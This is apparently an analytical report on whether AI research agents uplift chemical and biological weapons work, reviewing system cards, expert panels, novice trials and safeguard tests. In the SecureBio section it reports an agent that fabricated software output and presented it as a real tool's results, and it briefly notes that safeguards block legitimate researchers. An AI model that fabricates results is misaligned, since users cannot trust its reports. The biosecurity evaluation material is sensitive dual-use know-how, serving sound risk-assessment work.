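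Anthropic treats a median score of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and Mythos Preview got a 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts consistently praised its ability to "compress weeks of cross-disciplinary literature synthesis into a single session". This was their impression after using the model, since nobody timed the same work without it. OpenAI's experts had said something similar about ChatGPT agent nine months earlier.

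Several experts independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. Experts can judge the model's accuracy in their own fields, where they need little help, but are worse at judging whether it helped them in other fields, where they need more. An expert panel therefore cannot show directly what a novice would gain.

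The experts also found serious weaknesses. The model proposed complicated designs over simple ones that would work, and one expert said some of its suggestions would "actually guarantee failure". It stated guesses as confidently as established steps. When a user started from a flawed idea, the model tended to develop the idea instead of challenging it.

A second exercise had similar results. Ten biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence each spent up to 16 hours writing a plan with the model's help. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. However, a separate trial of written virology protocols did show a gain over a control group that had only the internet.

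Anthropic could not be confident whether Mythos Preview reached CB-1, but applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It also kept the model from general release, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities.

#### Saving time or replacing an expert

In April 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already described many models, because they make such teams more productive in general. By the time it released Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic had changed the threshold to cover models that can do the job of the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

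Under the new definition, a model could save an expert team months of reading and remain below the threshold, as long as the team still needed the specialist. One argument for this is that if every useful research tool crossed the threshold, developers could not use it to decide when to do something different. But speed can itself be dangerous. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It still concluded, with much less certainty than for earlier models, that the model did not reach CB-2. It responded by adding new classifiers that restrict use of the general release for advanced biology research.

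#### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes another expert panel. Reviewers called the model "a very reliable research partner" for synthesising and reviewing literature. The biology experts' median score was again 2, and those who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it very weak and gave it 0. With so few raters and only five possible scores, a panel like this can miss quite large improvements.

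Reviewers still found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and specific figures that were guesses. The model's first plans were too optimistic. It corrected them readily when challenged, but users who didn't know what to question carried the errors into their later work.

Anthropic also had some of its science fellows try the exercise. Their plans were only marginally feasible and had significant gaps, and they reported relying on their knowledge of the subject to ask questions that drew out useful answers. Judge Warren made much the same point about Howard Morland in 1979. Even when an agent searches for the documents, its user may still need to know what to ask.

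### The crop-disease exercise

The most direct test of whether a model can replace specialist knowledge used a defensive problem. Frontier Design Group ran it for Anthropic, first with Mythos 5 and later with Mythos 5.1. Teams of one PhD biologist and one expert in using language models had 16 hours to write a research plan for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Some of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the others were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

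Three generalist teams and three specialist teams worked with Mythos 5. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, even though the specialists included two of the world's leading experts on the disease. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability and suggested that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

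Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If specialist knowledge made no difference, every ranking of the teams would be equally likely, and generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time (in 4 of the 20 ways to place three generalist teams among six positions). The result fits the idea that the gap had closed, but it is no reason to think that generalists were better.

The repeat with Mythos 5.1 had two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. However, the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, while specialists kept a modest advantage. For instance, specialists noticed a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had not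 mentioned.

Neither exercise had a group without AI, so nobody knows how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been with only a search engine, or how much of the gap the model closed. The generalists were also far from novices, since they had doctorates in a related field and each worked with someone whose job was to get the best results from the model.

The estimates of time saved rest on opinion. Graders of the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. Compared with the exercise's 16 hours, or two working days, that average implies a speed-up of about 36 times. If the graders were thinking of one person's labour, the speed-up for the two-person teams was about half that, or 18 times. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of nine participants said that they could not have completed the task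 without the model.

These results are better evidence about compilation than most of the multiple-choice tests, because the teams had to find published work, combine it and turn it into a plan. But nobody tested the plans on plants, so the exercise doesn't show whether any of the strategies would have protected a crop.

### Later releases and other companies' agents

Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5.1 in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser restrictions. Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 ability, though it also called this a conservative assumption. It rated the remaining risk from known weapons as low but not negligible. It had rated that risk as very low for Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

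OpenAI has also released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The 2025 framework had called for halting further development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released Astra widely in September 2026. The overview gives no rating for biology. It reports that Astra is much harder to trick into giving harmful help than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

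A rating applies to the model and tools that the developer tested. Google's and xAI's research products run on their own models, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings do not apply to them. When a company builds a research agent on another developer's model, its scaffold may make the model better at research than it was in the developer's tests, but some of the developer's safeguards still apply. For example, if Anthropic's classifiers flag a request that comes through the interface other companies use to build products, Anthropic blocks it by default. In Anthropic's own apps, an older Claude model answers the flagged request instead. Open-weight research agents have no such check on requests.

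## What did outside assessors find?

Outside assessors found that ChatGPT agent's main advantage over earlier models in biology was its ability to find and combine literature. The biosecurity group SecureBio saw an improvement on ten questions chosen because they needed a thorough literature search, but little elsewhere. In a larger study published in February 2026, access to several AI tools raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, but the study can't show how much of that gain came from deep research.

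### SecureBio's test of ChatGPT agent

Before releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI gave eight members of SecureBio's AI team a helpful-only version. The team typed in questions by hand and compared the agent's answers with o3's. Some were control questions, which o3 and other leading models always got right, and the rest were hard questions, which o3 got right in at most three of ten runs. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

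SecureBio first tested the agent on 25 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It did no better than o3, answering the 10 control questions correctly and failing the 15 hard ones. People learn much of this skill in the lab, so reading more papers may not help much.

The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio picked ten of its questions that required a thorough literature search. The answer to each was in a single publication or had to be assembled from a particular set of them. A harmless equivalent is a question about acetate film that only one thesis answers. The agent got four of the ten right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

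Ten questions are a very small sample. If the agent had been no better than o3, it would have had about a 15% chance on each question, and the probability of getting at least four right would have been

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.15^k \, 0.85^{10-k} \approx 0.05$$

Luck is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since four out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. SecureBio also chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, in which case o3 would do a little better on a second try and the gap would shrink.

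An unplanned comparison gives some further support to the idea that searching made the difference. By the time SecureBio used two more sets of ten questions, one on work with human pathogens and one on general molecular biology, the agent had apparently changed. Instead of running long chains of searches, it answered after a single step of reasoning that usually took about 15 seconds, and it scored below o3. Other things about the agent may have changed too. This is also a practical problem with testing a live product, since it can change before the assessors have finished.

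Two of SecureBio's virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made it easier to get information from obscure publications. The agent could also handle a request with several parts, such as background, experimental design and practical advice, in one exchange. With earlier models, a user had to ask for these one at a time and know what to ask next. These findings are the impressions of two people who already knew the field.

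The agent was less reliable when it had to use specialist software. In one task, it failed to install a tool for designing proteins, wrote its own substitute programs, and presented their output as the tool's real results. o3 had done the same after similar failures. Readers can't check a fabricated software result by opening a source, as they can with a citation.

SecureBio concluded that the ability to retrieve and analyse several sources gave the agent "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. SecureBio's ten literature questions were harmless stand-ins for that kind of work. The team also tested the agent on some hazardous tasks that needed both searching and reasoning. The agent partly succeeded on one, avoiding an error that had usually stopped earlier models.

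### The other experts OpenAI engaged

Signature Science, which had assessed OpenAI's first deep research agent in February, also assessed ChatGPT agent. Its experts wrote scenarios about new biological threats and judged the agent's answers against OpenAI's risk levels. They found that it could synthesise published work effectively, including work relevant to new threats, but did not find it significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing a new threat that was both feasible and dangerous. They rated no conversation as Critical.

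This finding is reassuring about new threats, but much less so about the known threats that OpenAI's High threshold covers. An agent that is good at synthesizing existing literature but poor at inventing could reach High without coming near Critical.

OpenAI invited seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists, who compared the agent with other resources they knew and considered how much it would help different users. They thought an undergraduate who knew some biology would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement.

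The assessors estimated the days of research saved and the months lost to errors without measuring either. Nobody had a graduate student do the same research with and without the agent, or counted how often a user acted on a wrong detail.

### A larger study of novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when people without biology training use AI for biology tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). The work came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers.

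The study had two groups. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered short questions over two months. They alternated between questions where they could use AI and questions where they had only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program. They worked on longer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

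Participants without AI had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results. Those with AI could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, but only once an hour.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
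| Coding task on assembling DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This appears to be a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference slightly. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If accuracy without AI is 5%, multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives

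$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 4.16 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.22, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.18$$

This matches the study's adjusted accuracy of "over 17%" with AI. Accuracy itself therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large gain and far clearer than anything in the two trials from January 2024.

Four of the tests also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology test.

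People without AI may have scored low partly because they lacked motivation. Participants earned $28 or $50 an hour, depending on the group, with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop once they felt they were making no progress. Someone with a serious purpose might search for longer. Without a bonus, though, participants also had little reason to cheat by using AI when they weren't supposed to. The short-question results also depend heavily on how well ten particular people used AI, no matter how many questions they answered.

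#### How much came from deep research?

The study compares the internet with a bundle of AI tools. To isolate the effect of deep research, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to add a group with every tool except Gemini Deep Research, or randomize which tasks allowed it. Participants instead chose when to use it, and used it on 37.5% of the tasks that allowed AI.

Comparing those tasks with the other 62.5% would not reliably show whether deep research helped. If people saved their one request an hour for the hardest questions, deep research would look useless even if it helped a lot, and if the most diligent people used it most, it would look better than it was. The hourly limit also allowed only one or two requests on a 90-minute question, whereas a normal user could run one search after another. The study's software logged every message to the other models but not the deep research requests,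 so the team had to ask participants for their reports.

The participants' written reflections give some clues about where the gain came from. Of those with AI, 93.5% used it for research and 80.5% asked it directly for answers to key questions. When participants were asked which kind of help had been most useful, 35% of responses named explanations of concepts and 25% named finding information. Zhang and colleagues suspect that correcting major mistakes mattered more than either, because responses showed much more of it with AI. The estimated increase was 37 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from about 6 to 67, and an AI model did the labelling. The study is therefore not strong evidence that most of the gain came from literature search.

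#### The task with the key paper supplied

AI made no significant difference in the long virology task, which took up to 13 hours, including two hours of preparatory reading. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main paper the task depended on, and they suggest that this turned a problem of finding literature into one of interpreting a paper. Someone working alone would first have had to find the paper and recognise its importance, and an AI tool might have helped most with that step.

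A direct test of this explanation would need four groups. Let $A$ be the average score with AI and $I$ the score with only the internet, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for groups without and with the paper. The extra benefit of AI when people must find the paper themselves is

$$(A_0 - I_0) - (A_1 - I_1)$$

Zhang and colleagues measured only the second bracket, which was $53.4 - 58.2 = -4.8$ points. Without the first, their explanation remains a reasonable guess. Any of three problems could have hidden a benefit: only about 15 people attempted the task, some models refused to help, and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a section that the grading rubric covered.

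The same task provides better evidence about the models. When Zhang and colleagues gave it to AI models alone, with web access but without the paper, the models that answered were consistently able to find suitable literature themselves. General models from mid-2025 could therefore find the key paper. The study does not show how much time this would have saved a novice.

#### What limited the novices

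On most of the tests, the best AI model working alone beat the novices who used AI. In molecular biology, it scored 49.2% and they scored 25.3%. Many novices would have done better by copying the best model's answer, but they had no reliable way to identify it. Most (83.1%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When participants said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

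This suggests that the 4.16 figure could understate what the tools made possible, and newer models are much better than those in the study. But the gap between the model's score and the user's is a kind of barrier, and reports with more citations would lower it only if users could tell which ones to trust.

Safeguards did little to stop the participants. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign in their written reflections of trouble getting past safeguards. This figure counts silence as no trouble, and about a quarter of these participants did mention a refusal at some point. Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory skills, which most safeguards are not meant to block. The figure is good evidence that people could get help with dual-use biology in 2025, but weaker evidence about openly malicious requests.

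### Tests of newer models

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had turned off its biological content filters for the assessment, but the models could still refuse requests. The later version scored 52% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than every human expert who took it. SecureBio reported that three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking to the models.

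The assessors' comments on the models' work with literature were mostly favourable. Given papers with conflicting findings, the models offered balanced arguments and pointed out how differences between the experimental systems might explain the conflict. They compiled a complicated set of protocols for growing specialised cells from stem cells and noted where the articles disagreed. One model proposed a series of experiments to follow a published study, and these largely matched what the researchers had since done but not yet published. The models also flagged gaps in their knowledge more readily than o3 had, and one declined to name researchers because it might invent them.

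The later version still misread some papers. In one case it drew a conclusion that the cited paper did not support, repeated it when questioned, and dropped it only when the expert pointed out the mistake. A novice who asked "are you sure?" could have become more confident in the false claim. The expert caught the error by knowing the subject or reading the paper, and novices hope to avoid having to do either.

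SecureBio found that the models generally withheld detailed procedures but sometimes supplied the search terms an outsider would need to find existing ones. It also found that a refusal could contain part of the answer it was meant to withhold. SecureBio judged that the models probably gave limited help to novices but might help experienced people choose a direction and identify the hard steps.

OpenAI gave a limited group of organisations access to its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists the model's score on World-Class Biology as 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio had chosen its ten literature questions for ChatGPT agent from this test, but the later scores cover a much broader set of questions, so they don't measure literature search alone.

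Another SecureBio test, closer to the practical use of published work, required the model to read a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and rebuild the tool from the description. On average, Sol's versions achieved 82% of the performance that the papers reported. This is strong evidence that a model can sometimes turn a paper into a working product, at least when the product is software and the model can run and correct its own attempts. Mistakes in laboratory methods take longer and cost more to correct.

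SecureBio's scientists found that Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, though the experts still had to supply judgement and perspective. Sol's safeguards were only moderately strict. It refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models from 10 developers, so a user refused by one model can often try another.

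Agents also became better at operating scientific software, a clear weakness of ChatGPT agent. At RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could choose biological tools and take the first steps in using them. The team thought this could lower the expertise a person needs, and recommended further tests of whether agents can produce useful designs. Progress on this would make compiled literature more useful, because an agent could apply a published method as well as describe it.

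### Reviews of the developers' decisions

Some outside reviewers assessed how developers had interpreted their own tests but ran no new ones. Teran wrote *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. Teran praised OpenAI for treating the agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence and for publishing a detailed system card, but asked how well the safeguards would withstand attempts to trick them, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could detect a malicious user.

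The last question matters especially for a research agent. OpenAI expected a serious attempt to take weeks or months of use. But if the agent shortens the reading stage as much as the seven specialists thought, that stage would produce fewer conversations, giving OpenAI fewer chances to notice a pattern. The later stages would still take time.

Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 received less outside scrutiny. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed for a new chemical or biological weapon, and the public evidence supports this. Its experts found that the model had poor strategic judgement and gave overconfident technical advice, which are serious faults in a substitute for a specialist. But the decision depended heavily on the opinions of a few people, and only three experts assessed the model's help with chemistry.

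Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, though it gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to examine other risks, such as harmful actions by the model itself. An assessor with access to the unpublished expert ratings, and a chance to question Anthropic about them, could check whether they justified the conclusion, without necessarily repeating all the tests.

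Anthropic may also have tested the model with too small a budget. In an automated test of biological sequence design, it gave the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens, while people had two to three hours. A million tokens cost about $50 at the price of the public version, Fable 5.1. Two to three hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour would cost $400 to $600, or 8 to 12 times as much. Since models often do better when they can read and reason for longer, the result may understate what a determined user could achieve by spending more. Anthropic could settle this by reporting how the score changes with a larger budget.

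Brent and McKelvey (2025) of RAND made a broader criticism in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that safety assessments relied on flawed benchmarks and gave too much weight to tacit knowledge, and so might create a false sense of security. Their criticism applies most directly to a developer that declares a model safe because written help is not enough. It applies less to a precautionary rating such as OpenAI's, which did not depend on proof that novices could succeed.

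The interviews in NTI's *aixbio horizon scan spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards often block legitimate researchers from harmless uses of AI in biology.

### Who paid for, gave access to and published the assessments

Most of these assessments depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Without it, outsiders could have tested the products only after release, and only with their filters and trained refusals in place.

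| Assessment | Who gave access to the models | Who paid | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio on ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Signature Science and the seven specialists on ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Novice study | No special access, since the models were public | No funder named | Scale AI and SecureBio |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Not stated | SecureBio |
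| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not stated in SecureBio's summary | SecureBio |

The main change over this period was who published the findings. In 2025, OpenAI reported SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent in its system card. By 2026, SecureBio was publishing its own reports on OpenAI's models, so it could decide which findings to emphasise.

SecureBio's income includes a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, grants from an AI industry forum, and a US government contract, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). SecureBio also licenses its tests to several leading AI companies, so some of the companies it assesses are its customers. It belongs to a group of organisations that won a three-year European Commission contract to monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats easier to carry out.

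SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. It accepts developers' money for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it says it discloses in every public report whether it received funding. Developers see a report in advance and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. These rules address direct pressure, but they do less about an assessor's need to keep the developer's goodwill in order to be invited back, which is one reason government contracts matter.

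Time is another constraint. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that assessors sometimes do pre-release testing under significant time pressure. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, while a serious attacker could spend months with a released model.

Readers also cannot check much of this work. SecureBio withholds hazardous details, and it keeps World-Class Biology private so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. Both precautions are sensible, but they mean the public has to trust the result of four out of ten, which is the most direct outside evidence on literature search.

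## What does a compiled report leave undone?

Even an accurate report leaves its reader to choose a workable plan, get the materials and equipment, do the work by hand, and repeat whatever fails. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models completed a demanding series of biology tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, though they tended to get further. They lacked practical skill, but many had also received wrong advice from the models, which better models can fix.

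The archivist with the acetate film faces the same steps on a small scale. A good report might recommend cold storage and an acid-absorbing material. The archivist still has to decide which to pay for, set up a cold store with steady humidity, learn to handle brittle film without cracking it, and wait months to see whether the acid readings fall.

### What tacit knowledge is

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and 1960s, and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the turn that restores balance has a radius of roughly

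$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the angle of lean and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and a learner who memorises it will still fall off.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by following British teams that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No team succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The length of one electrical lead mattered, for example, but builders could copy it correctly without realising that it was important.

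Collins later distinguished between know-how that people could write down but haven't, bodily skill, and knowledge that exists only within a group. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, call similar categories weak, somatic and communal. A deep research agent can help most with the first, because somebody may have mentioned the missing detail in a thesis or an online forum. It can describe a bodily skill but can't practise it for the user, and it can't supply a team that has worked together for years.

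Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies these ideas to state weapons programmes. A Soviet institute designed two biological weapons and sent samples and extensive protocols to the plants that would produce them. Neither weapon could go into production until the designers came to help. One plant needed five years, partly because its staff had to adapt the process to their own equipment, skills and surroundings. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

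This case is strong evidence that documents were not enough for industrial production, even for state-backed professionals, but weaker evidence about a small project, which may never need to scale up. The staff also couldn't question their documents, whereas someone with an AI model can describe a failure and ask what went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a user without the relevant skills cannot tell whether the answer is right, and that even a correct answer does not give them those skills.

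### How much of it can people look up?

OpenAI tested models on tacit knowledge with unpublished multiple-choice questions that it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. To answer some of them, a person would normally have to know people in the field or track down a paper's authors. Others were meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedure. In July 2025 every model tested scored above 63%, the level of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

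OpenAI saw a small gain from browsing on this test, 4 points for the first deep research agent. The answer key was not online, so some supposedly unwritten knowledge must have been on the web or close enough to something there for a model to work it out. But because the gain was small, most of the models' success came from what they had learned in training.

The gap between 63% and 80% fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that no one person holds all the knowledge a project needs, although pooling answers also cancels out individual mistakes. The multiple-choice format makes the models look more capable than they are.

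Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Their estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
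| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Those students had teachers and working laboratories, so the figure shows that the skills are common but not that they are easy to learn alone. They disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mostly about how far down the table a harmful project has to go. The Soviet plant got stuck on adapting a protocol, which is near the bottom of the table.

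### Choosing a plan that will work

A report can list ten published methods without showing which one its reader could carry out. Anthropic's trial of written virology protocols comes closest to testing this. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a procedure that is published but hard even for experts. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical points, and failing any one of these would have ruined the procedure.

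The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures.

These averages are still far from a workable protocol. If each of the 18 points had the same, independent chance of failure, an average of 4.3 failures would mean that the chance of getting everything right was

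$$\left(1 - \frac{4.3}{18}\right)^{18} \approx 0.007$$

or less than 1%. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. At exactly 1.8, the same calculation gives 15%. Real errors cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause several, so the true chances are probably somewhat higher. A person at the bench could also discover and correct some errors after a failed attempt.

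The groups were too small for precise comparisons between models. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using its successor, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a human partner and averaged 4.0 failures. The biologists seem to have added little to the protocols the model could write alone, which is worrying if a novice could get the same document. But Anthropic stresses that there would still be a large gap between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

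In Anthropic's other trial, ten similar biologists planned a whole catastrophic scenario. Graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and even the best plans had technical gaps. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model helps people elaborate plans drawn from the literature but does not separate workable plans from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. The trial had no control group, so the uplift ratings were the graders' opinion.

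More recent models still have trouble with this kind of judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Agents were given everything the laboratory knew at the time, but not its decision, and were asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Even a very good agent would probably score below 100%, because a laboratory's own choice is not always the best one.

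One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to recognize that it mattered. Supplying such a hint usually takes an experienced scientist. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

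Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of AI help with hands-on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the usual safety classifiers.

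The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Their five tasks were to measure liquids accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus not known to cause disease, and measure RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

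Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the ranking. Hong and colleagues had expected rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

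Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

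A count of finished tasks also doesn't measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI had completed the step. People with AI started more tasks and got further before stopping. In a real project, someone who has got further may need only more time to finish.

More than half of the novices in the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. The result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills, but the small number of completed sequences shows that doing several such tasks in a row is much harder.

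### Why gains on paper shrink at the bench

In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from the same period, AI raised accuracy on computer-based tasks by a factor of about 3.5. That is well above Active Site's estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, and above the top of its interval. The tasks and participants also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the move from computer to laboratory, but there are several good reasons to expect AI to help less in the laboratory.

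Experts write most test questions, and they supply the relevant facts in the right vocabulary. A novice whose cells look wrong has to notice the problem, describe it, and guess which detail matters. Pictures could help, but 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded one.

Demonstration also teaches some skills better than text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

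Published papers also mostly show experiments that worked. OpenAI built the test in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) from raw results for a similar reason: charts and images selected for papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A report that an agent compiles from published papers will have the same omissions.

Trained scientists also use AI mostly at their desks. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) describes interviews with 12 laboratory and field scientists, most of whom used AI for planning, data analysis or writing, separately from their physical work. One used it only at home or in an office next to the laboratory.

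#### Wrong advice, not only clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that the simplest explanation of the Active Site result, that the models gave good advice and the novices lacked the skill to follow it, is only partly right. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at the DNA task, which began with choosing which pieces to join and how, a step people could do entirely on a computer.

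| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the pieces they requested included the right ones. Many had also requested several extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out.

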